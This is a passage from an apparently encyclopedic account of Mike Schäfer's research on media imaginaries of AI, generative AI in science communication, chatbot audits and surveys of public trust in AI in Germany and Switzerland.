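A comparison summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that another platform could have given a different picture. It contrasts WeChat authors, treated as a cultural elite, with the general public on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Among those who recommended ways to govern AI, the WeChat authors put more emphasis on the government and the Zhihu authors put more on people's own responsibility. The Zhihu authors also trusted companies less to regulate themselves. The study by Zeng and colleagues is therefore good evidence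 of what people could read about AI on WeChat, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of it.

### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Much of Schäfer's later research on AI in the media uses the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary, a widely shared vision of the future people expect a technology to bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They tied imaginaries to the nation-state, arguing that an imaginary presents a future as both attainable and something the state ought to pursue. This helps explain why two countries can develop the same technology in different ways.

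In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions rest on a shared idea of the social order that science and technology can help to create. Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne explain in *Shaping the future* (2025) that the new definition also covered the visions of companies, social movements and professional societies. By this definition, the vision in a minister's speech about self-driving cars becomes an imaginary only if many people share it and institutions sustain it, for example through laws and budgets.

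Mager and Katzenbach (2021), in *Future imaginaries in the making and governing of digital technology*, moved further from the idea that each nation has a single vision of technology. They describe imaginaries as multiple, contested and commodified, and conclude that technology companies increasingly dominate them. Christian Katzenbach, a communication researcher at the University of Bremen, became Schäfer's main partner in his work on AI.

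Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications up to December 2021 that cited the concept's two founding works, and they warn that scholars may keep applying it without adding much analysis. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, raises a more basic objection by asking how a community adopting a vision differs from many individuals who influence one another and end up with similar views. If there is no difference, calling a vision "collectively held" doesn't explain why it spread, since we call it collective because it has spread. Carrigan thinks researchers should settle this question with evidence in each case, and that the language of imaginaries tends to discourage them from doing so.

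Richter, too, notes that scholars often find the concept underdeveloped and hard to turn into a method. She, Katzenbach and Schäfer applied it to AI in a 2023 handbook chapter. In 2025, Saba Rebecca Brause and other members of the group published a version for research on public communication. It defines imaginaries as "publicly constructed visions of (un)desirable socio-technical futures" that can guide action, attract resources, and help bring those futures about or prevent them. The definition covers fears as well as hopes, although Jasanoff had already allowed for resistance to undesirable futures.

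In her interview study, Richter used this framework to code who promotes a vision, which form of AI it concerns, what the vision is, whether it is desirable, which place and time it refers to, and what is supposed to follow from it. If a health minister promises money for diagnostic software so that rural hospitals will be as good as city hospitals by 2030, the minister is the proponent and diagnostic software is the form of AI. The vision is equal care, which is desirable and set in the countryside in 2030, and the implication is public spending.

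This largely answers the complaint that nobody knows what to look for. Two researchers can code the same article and check whether they agree, and they can compare a Chinese article with a German one. But it doesn't answer Carrigan's objection, because the framework sets no threshold for how many people must share a vision, and the new definition no longer requires that people hold it collectively or that institutions stabilize it. That makes imaginaries easier to find in newspapers but harder to distinguish from frames, which researchers had studied for decades. To show that a vision matters beyond the news, researchers would still have to trace it into laws, budgets or products.

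### China, Germany and the United States

The framework came out of the project "Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence". IKMZ's *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* dates the project to 2021–2024 and lists a budget of 633,637 Swiss francs from the Swiss and German research foundations. *Imaginaries of Artificial Intelligence* from ZeMKI, the media research center at the University of Bremen, gives 2025 as the end date. The German foundation's record, DFG's *Die "Imaginaries" Künstlicher Intelligenz*, lists Katzenbach as the applicant and Schäfer as the cooperation partner.

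The team chose China, the US and Germany, which all matter for AI but differ in politics and media. The University of Bremen's *Who Shapes the Discussion on AI* contrasts China's authoritarian media system with commercial media in the US and strong public broadcasting in Germany. The researchers studied news coverage and social media and interviewed experts.

The team followed the Twitter debate about AI in Germany and the US from 2012 to 2021. At first, private individuals ran many of the influential accounts, and then companies became more important. From about 2019, more people from politics and non-governmental organizations joined in. Business was more dominant in the US than in Germany throughout. Richter reports that the team coded the 1,000 accounts with the most retweet influence in each language, so the results describe the most prominent voices, not the average user. The team also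 tried to include the Chinese platform Weibo but could not collect comparable data.

Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng then used 40 expert interviews to compare the visions in the three countries. According to ZeMKI's *New Publication Explores Global AI Imaginaries* (2025), the idea of an "AI race" came up in all three but meant different things. European interviewees emphasized regulation and digital sovereignty, Americans often spoke of competition through innovation, and state-driven visions dominated in China. The Chinese interviews included no journalists or members of non-governmental organizations, so the prominence of the state there may partly reflect who was willing to talk.

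Schäfer, Brause, Heng Yang and Zeng presented a study of newspaper coverage of AI in healthcare at a conference panel published as *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries* (Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues, 2024). The study covered five leading newspapers in each country from 2012 to 2021. The researchers trained a separate topic model for each country and qualitatively analyzed the one healthcare topic that each model produced. They also recorded who was speaking, an element they took partly from the genome studies.

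| Country | Visions of AI in healthcare | Distinctive speakers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Better care for individual patients; managing pandemics in hospitals and among patients | Civil society |
| Germany | Better care for individual patients | Civil society |
| China | More capacity and uniform standards of care nationwide; controlling epidemics from above | Government |

Speakers from the technology sector helped construct all five visions. Scientists had held the strongest position in the genome debate, so in both cases people with a stake in the technology did much to explain it to the public. The researchers link the differences between countries to their health systems and suggest that traditional German caution about new technology may explain why Germany had only one vision. That last explanation is speculative, and the researchers would have missed German articles on AI and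 the pandemic if the German model sorted them into a different topic.

In the project's broadest study of the news, published in 2026, Zeng, Daniela Mahl, Schäfer, Brause and Katzenbach analyzed 18,746 articles on AI from the three countries, according to ZeMKI's *New Publication about the Discursive Order of AI* (2026). The articles were published between 2012 and 2024, an average of about 480 per country per year, and the period includes the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

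The study introduces the concept of a "global discursive order". Countries compete for economic and political influence through AI, and part of this competition is over how people talk about the technology. Governments and industries want the public to see its consequences their way. Schäfer's earlier count of climate coverage treated 27 countries as separate cases, while the new concept also covers the relations between national debates.

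Zeng and colleagues found a distinct profile for each country, but also overlapping trends and what they call cross-national reflexivity, in which the debates take account of one another. One of Richter's interviewees described a common version of this as "Europe regulates" and "America innovates". The word "order" suggests something stronger, that some countries have more power than others to set the terms of debate. Frequent references to the US in German newspapers would show that Germans pay attention to American AI, but not that American views had shaped German ones.

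Regulation was a theme in the project's other material. On Twitter, the social significance of AI and the need for rules received more attention toward the end of the period. The experts disagreed mainly about who should make the rules. Katzenbach and Richter presented an early analysis of the interviews at the same panel as the healthcare study. In it, German officials and campaigners connected regulation with sovereignty, people in German industry were more concerned with who should regulate, and people in Silicon Valley emphasized self-regulation by companies.

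Risk was much less visible in the healthcare coverage. All five visions were about benefits, although the framework also allows for feared futures. Because one would expect hope to dominate coverage of healthcare, this is weak evidence of how newspapers treat the risks of AI in general. Retweets and 40 interviews also cannot show what share of the news dealt with risk or regulation.

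## Research and public statements on generative AI (from 2023)

A few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the editors of the *Journal of Science Communication* asked Schäfer, a member of their editorial board, whether he knew someone who could write about its potential for the field. He suggested himself, as he recalled in 2024 on the podcast South of Two Degrees. His essay, "The Notorious GPT" (2023), is about generative AI, systems that produce new text, images or other output in response to a prompt.

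Until then he had mostly studied AI as a topic of public debate. But people can now also ask a chatbot about vaccines or glaciers, which makes AI a means of science communication as well. He called AI "doubly fascinating" for this reason.

### The promise of dialogue and the fear of errors

Many scholars of science communication prefer dialogue to lectures. On the podcast, Schäfer described a citizen conference on biotechnology that was meant to bring young adults together with experts and other stakeholders. Such events take a lot of time and work, and they reach few people. The participants also select themselves, since only certain kinds of people would agree to spend several weekends discussing stem cells.

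Schäfer saw chatbots as a chance to make dialogue about science more democratic. A chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, and they can ask questions they might find embarrassing in a lecture hall and ask again until they understand the answer. In Amplifying Research's *AI For Science Communication* (2025), he added that the hardest part of this dialogue is talking with people who have no interest in science, and that AI could help do this on a large scale.

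The argument about scale is convincing, but the one about uninterested people is less so, because they have to ask the chatbot something first. They may well get some science when they ask about back pain or a new heating system, but they are unlikely to ask about subjects like neutrinos.

Schäfer also wants dialogue to work in both directions, so that scientists learn what worries the public. Scientists can't learn this from chatbot conversations unless someone collects and studies the questions people ask, and the chatbot companies hold those records.

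One risk is that a large language model, which produces text from statistical patterns in its training data, can give a wrong number or an invented reference as smoothly as a correct one. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, over such errors shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Easily produced text could also bury reliable information, a danger Schäfer called "wrongness at scale", a phrase he borrowed from an article on the website Nieman Lab. He also mentioned deliberate disinformation and the threat to the jobs of science communicators at institutions that are short of money.

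He collected most of these hopes and fears from other people and did not claim to know which would come true. He already saw clear progress in accuracy from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In 2024 he said the models made far fewer factual mistakes, though some of their references still did not exist. Companies have since replaced those models with much better ones, so the early error rates have little bearing on what users get today. The fear of misuse is harder to dismiss because better models can also write better propaganda.

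### Four tasks for research

Schäfer found little research that could settle these questions. When he searched the literature database Scopus in February 2023 for publications on both "science communication" and "artificial intelligence", he got only a handful of results. He proposed four lines of work:

- **Communication about AI.** Who promotes which picture of the technology, how do the media present it, and what do people make of it? His own project on China, Germany and the United States belongs here.
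- **Communication with AI.** How do people and chatbots deal with each other? Schäfer's example was an analysis by Kaiping Chen and colleagues of about 20,000 dialogues between GPT-3 and 3,290 people on climate change and Black Lives Matter. GPT-3 gave climate change deniers more research results and links than it gave others, but in more negative and emotional language.
- **Effects on the wider system.** Will small organizations catch up with powerful ones, now that both have the same tools? Do chatbots explain climate science better than other fields because it has regular, public summaries of the evidence? New divides between users could also arise, either because some cannot afford the tools or because some use them less skillfully.
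- **Theory.** Scholars often distinguish misinformation, which people spread by mistake, from disinformation, which they spread on purpose. The distinction depends on the speaker's intention, and it is unclear what that would mean for a chatbot.

Research on AI in science communication grew quickly. In 2024 Schäfer and his department colleagues Sabrina Heike Kessler, Daniela Mahl and Sophia Volk held a conference on the subject in Zurich, which drew 49 submissions. *Science Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kessler, Mahl and colleagues, 2025) introduces the resulting special issue of the *Journal of Science Communication*. The four organizers also wrote a review for the issue. They searched the three leading science communication journals and found 35 articles on AI published up to 2024. Only two appeared before 2020, and more than 40 percent appeared in 2024.

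The table compares these 35 articles with the ten other contributions to the special issue.

| Line of research | Articles up to 2024 | Special issue | Example from the special issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication about AI | 25 | 3 | Pictures of AI in the German press |
| Communication with AI | 5 | 5 | Trust in avatars that explain science |
| Effects on the wider system | 5 | 1 | How ideas about YouTube's algorithm shape science videos |
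| Theory and methods | 0 | 1 | ChatGPT as a coder of news articles |

Researchers had thus mostly taken a familiar approach, studying public debate about a new technology. About 17 percent of the 35 articles dealt specifically with generative AI. Most authors worked in Western countries, most often the United States, followed by Germany and the United Kingdom.

The review probably misses some relevant work. It included only articles with the words "artificial intelligence" in their title, abstract or keywords, so it would have missed one that mentioned only ChatGPT. Researchers who study conversations with machines also have their own journals. The boundaries of the sample are not quite clear either, since the reviewers discuss Zeng, Chan and Schäfer's study of WeChat among their examples, although it appeared in a journal outside the three. These problems are unlikely to reverse a ratio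 of 25 to 5, but that ratio covers only science communication journals, and research on chatbots as a whole may look different.

The special issue has a different balance, partly because the editors chose whom to invite. In one of its studies, Justus Henke compared 2023 and 2024 surveys of German university press offices and found that more were using AI in 2024, especially to write text. Less is known about scientists' use of AI, so a University of Zurich project has invited researchers from all disciplines to an anonymous survey, according to NCCR MARVEL's *UZH Survey on Researchers' Science Communication and AI Use* (2026). Anyone in research can take part, whether or not they use AI, but people with strong opinions about it may be more willing to spend the 15 to 20 minutes required.

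### Testing what chatbots tell people about science

Volk, Schäfer, Damiano Lombardi, Mahl and Xiaoyue Yan treated ChatGPT as a survey respondent. They wrote open questions about science and profiles based on different audiences, from people enthusiastic about science to people who distrust it. They interviewed different versions of the chatbot 80 times, as Schäfer explained on South of Two Degrees, and published the results in 2024.

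ChatGPT gave every profile the same basic answer on climate change, that it is real and humans cause it. Enthusiasts got a short statement about the scientific consensus, while skeptics got an acknowledgment that some doubts about science can be reasonable, followed by an explanation of why human-caused climate change was not in doubt. On other subjects, the team found a bias toward the natural sciences and technology, and toward a positivist view of research, which takes those fields as the model for all science.

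Schäfer had not expected such agreement, because a model trained on the internet, which is full of climate change denial, could have repeated some of it. He concluded that OpenAI had removed the denial in training. That is the most plausible explanation, but outsiders cannot check it without access to the training process.

The profiles are a weaker point because telling ChatGPT that a user distrusts science gives it a clear instruction, and real users seldom introduce themselves this way. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-3 with real people and found a worse tone toward deniers. The results may differ because ChatGPT was a newer system with more training in politeness, or because a described skeptic is easier to respond to than a real one.

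Schäfer also worked on the technical side of the problem. In 2024, Jannis Bulian, Schäfer and nine co-authors, including Google researchers, published *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* at the International Conference on Machine Learning. This was an unusual venue for a communication scholar, and the paper brought questions from his field to people who build such models. It also fits his and Wessler's 2020 call to study technologies earlier.

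According to the University of Zurich, Schäfer has worked on science communication with institutions including Google DeepMind and the World Health Organization. He co-authored a 2025 study, led by Mahl, of responsible AI in public health communication. The study used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel of experts in several rounds so that the experts can reconsider their answers.

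Two publications from 2026 extend this work. Qi Xi, Jing Zeng, Zhanghao Li and Schäfer studied whether personalized conversations with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, can change how people in China see genetically modified food. The earlier ChatGPT interviews dealt with what a chatbot writes, while this study examined its effect on what readers believe. Schäfer, Chen, Mahl, James Painter and Volk also reviewed how AI is changing climate communication. In 2024, Schäfer had praised tools that connect language models to climate research and warned that training the models takes a great deal of electricity.

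### Do people trust AI on science?

Schäfer, Bastian Kremer, Niels Mede and Liliann Fischer based *Trust in Science, Trust in ChatGPT?* (2024) on the German Science Barometer, a survey from the summer of 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots. The polling company Kantar conducted it for Wissenschaft im Dialog, an organization that promotes science communication. The survey covered German speakers aged 14 and over in private households. Kremer and Fischer worked for the organization, and Schäfer advised the survey.

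Germans generally did not put much trust in generative AI as a source on science. To explain the differences between people, the team used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships at once, including chains in which one factor influences a second and the second influences a third. According to the model, people who trusted science in general were also more likely to trust AI as a source about it, and their trust in science depended largely on their knowledge about science.

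Trust in scientists carried over to the chatbot, possibly because people with no experience of the tool judged it by what they thought of science and technology overall. Schäfer said in 2024 that many answers were more of a projection than a report of experience. The survey captured a single point in time, so the researchers based the order of the factors on theory rather than data. The role of knowledge is slightly at odds with the later study of 68 countries, where a university education made hardly any difference to trust in scientists. The measures differ, though, since a person can know a lot about science without a degree.

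In an experiment in the special issue, Beckmann, Link and Bachl showed Germans arguments for flu vaccination, some written by medical experts and some by AI. Kessler and colleagues report that participants rated the experts' arguments higher even without knowing who had written them. The results also favored the humans in a second experiment, which labeled the source of each argument. Prejudice against AI therefore cannot explain the whole difference, at least for the AI texts of that time.

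Greussing, Guenther and colleagues surveyed people in seven countries in 2023 and 2024 for *Exploring temporal and cross-national patterns* (2025) and found that using ChatGPT for information about science had become far more common. Reported use was highest in Taiwan, Israel and South Korea. People who used it this way trusted AI more than non-users did and mostly understood its limits better. Trust may therefore rise as more people gain experience, but people who already trusted AI may simply have started using it earlier.

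The Swiss Science Barometer survey, conducted from 13 June to 10 July 2025, included questions about AI. The title of Schäfer and Metag's March 2026 article on AI and Swiss science communication, *Increasingly Used, Sceptically Viewed*, sums up the survey well. According to the Wissenschaftsbarometer Schweiz brochure, 30 percent of respondents had never used a program such as ChatGPT, and 24 percent used one very often. Only 14 percent had high or very high trust in information about science from AI, while 47 percent had low or very low trust. The rest chose the middle of the scale. Even so, AI tools had overtaken radio, podcasts and messaging apps as a source of information about science.

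People can use a chatbot often without trusting it much. Someone may use one every day to write emails and still doubt what it says about medicine. People may also check its answers, or use it because it is convenient. The published averages do not show whether frequent users trusted it more, so they cannot be compared with the seven-country study on that point.

In the same survey, 71 percent agreed that Switzerland needs its own AI applications to be independent of the US and China, while 44 percent thought that dependence on foreign AI harms Swiss science and 29 percent disagreed. The question about Swiss applications did not mention what a Swiss model would cost, so the result is better evidence that people want independence than that they would pay for it. When people were asked which of six subjects deserved research in the next 15 years, AI came last.

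These figures are less exact than they look. Only half of the respondents got the questions on AI, between 597 and 796 people depending on the question, and 21 percent of those invited took part in the survey. The brochure gives margins of error of no more than 2.5 percentage points, although even a simple random sample of this size has a margin of about 3.5 to 4 points for a share near one half. The gap between 47 and 14 percent is far too large for this to matter, but a change of three points in the next round could be due to sampling error alone.

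A newer Swiss survey of 1,035 people, commissioned by the comparison service Comparis in March 2026, suggests that AI is becoming an everyday way to look things up. According to Swissinfo, the most common use was searching the internet, at 41.6 percent, ahead of writing texts, at 31.4 percent. The survey's questions differed from the barometer's, so the two do not form a trend.

In 2025, Schäfer wrote several articles with Ortwin Renn and Thomas Sprenger about TechnikRadar, a survey of German attitudes to technology. They described Germans as discerning about technology rather than hostile to it, both curious about AI and distrustful of it, and eager to have a say in how it is used.

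Scheidegger reports in *Swiss People Highly Skeptical towards AI in Journalism* that only 23.8 percent of people in Switzerland would read articles written entirely by AI. They also want the media to disclose when they use it. Schäfer, who has co-written several chapters on the subject, pointed out on the podcast that this creates a dilemma for news organizations, because readers demand disclosure but trust a newsroom less when it discloses that it uses AI.

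### What Schäfer thinks should happen

Schäfer takes a moderate position on AI. In a July 2023 interview with the European Science-Media Hub, he called generative AI a "gamechanger" for science communication and said that it was here to stay. He advises scientists and communicators to try the tools and keep up with them, but to check what they produce. In another interview, summarized in the University of Zurich's *Science Communication in the Age of AI*, he said that the tools have become indispensable but cannot replace people's ability to engage critically with content.

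His most consistent position is that people can steer technology. He and Wessler argued this in 2020, and in the 2023 essay he applied it to products already on the market. He thought science communication researchers and practitioners could help identify and change the biases built into AI.

He also objects to who controls the technology. In 2023 he worried that a few Western corporations were taking over another basic technology, as they had with social media. A year later, on South of Two Degrees, he said that control by the big technology companies was "probably not the best way for such a pervasive technology". Users do not know how the models were trained, although the models increasingly shape public debate. He suggested it may be necessary to pressure companies into revealing more. He also asked whether universities should build their own models, but did not answer the question.

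His own experiment with DeepSeek shows that the word "Western" is dated. But his main concern does not depend on where a company is based, because a Chinese firm can also decide what its chatbot says about gene technology. Despite his criticism, he has worked with Google DeepMind. Such cooperation can give a researcher some of the insight he asks for, but it also gives critics a reason to ask how independent the results are.

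Schäfer has commented only briefly on regulation. He told the European Science-Media Hub that society might reduce the problems if it regulated and used AI "in the right way", but he did not propose particular rules. In the essay he cited the open call for a pause in AI development and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, both from 2023, as examples of a debate already under way, and endorsed neither. He also reported other scholars' claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence without endorsing it.

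In the 2023 interview and the 2024 podcast, the dangers Schäfer discusses concern public communication and the people who depend on it: false information, hidden biases, lost jobs, copyright, and a growing gap between those who can use AI well and those who cannot. Neither deals with the risk that AI could cause human extinction.
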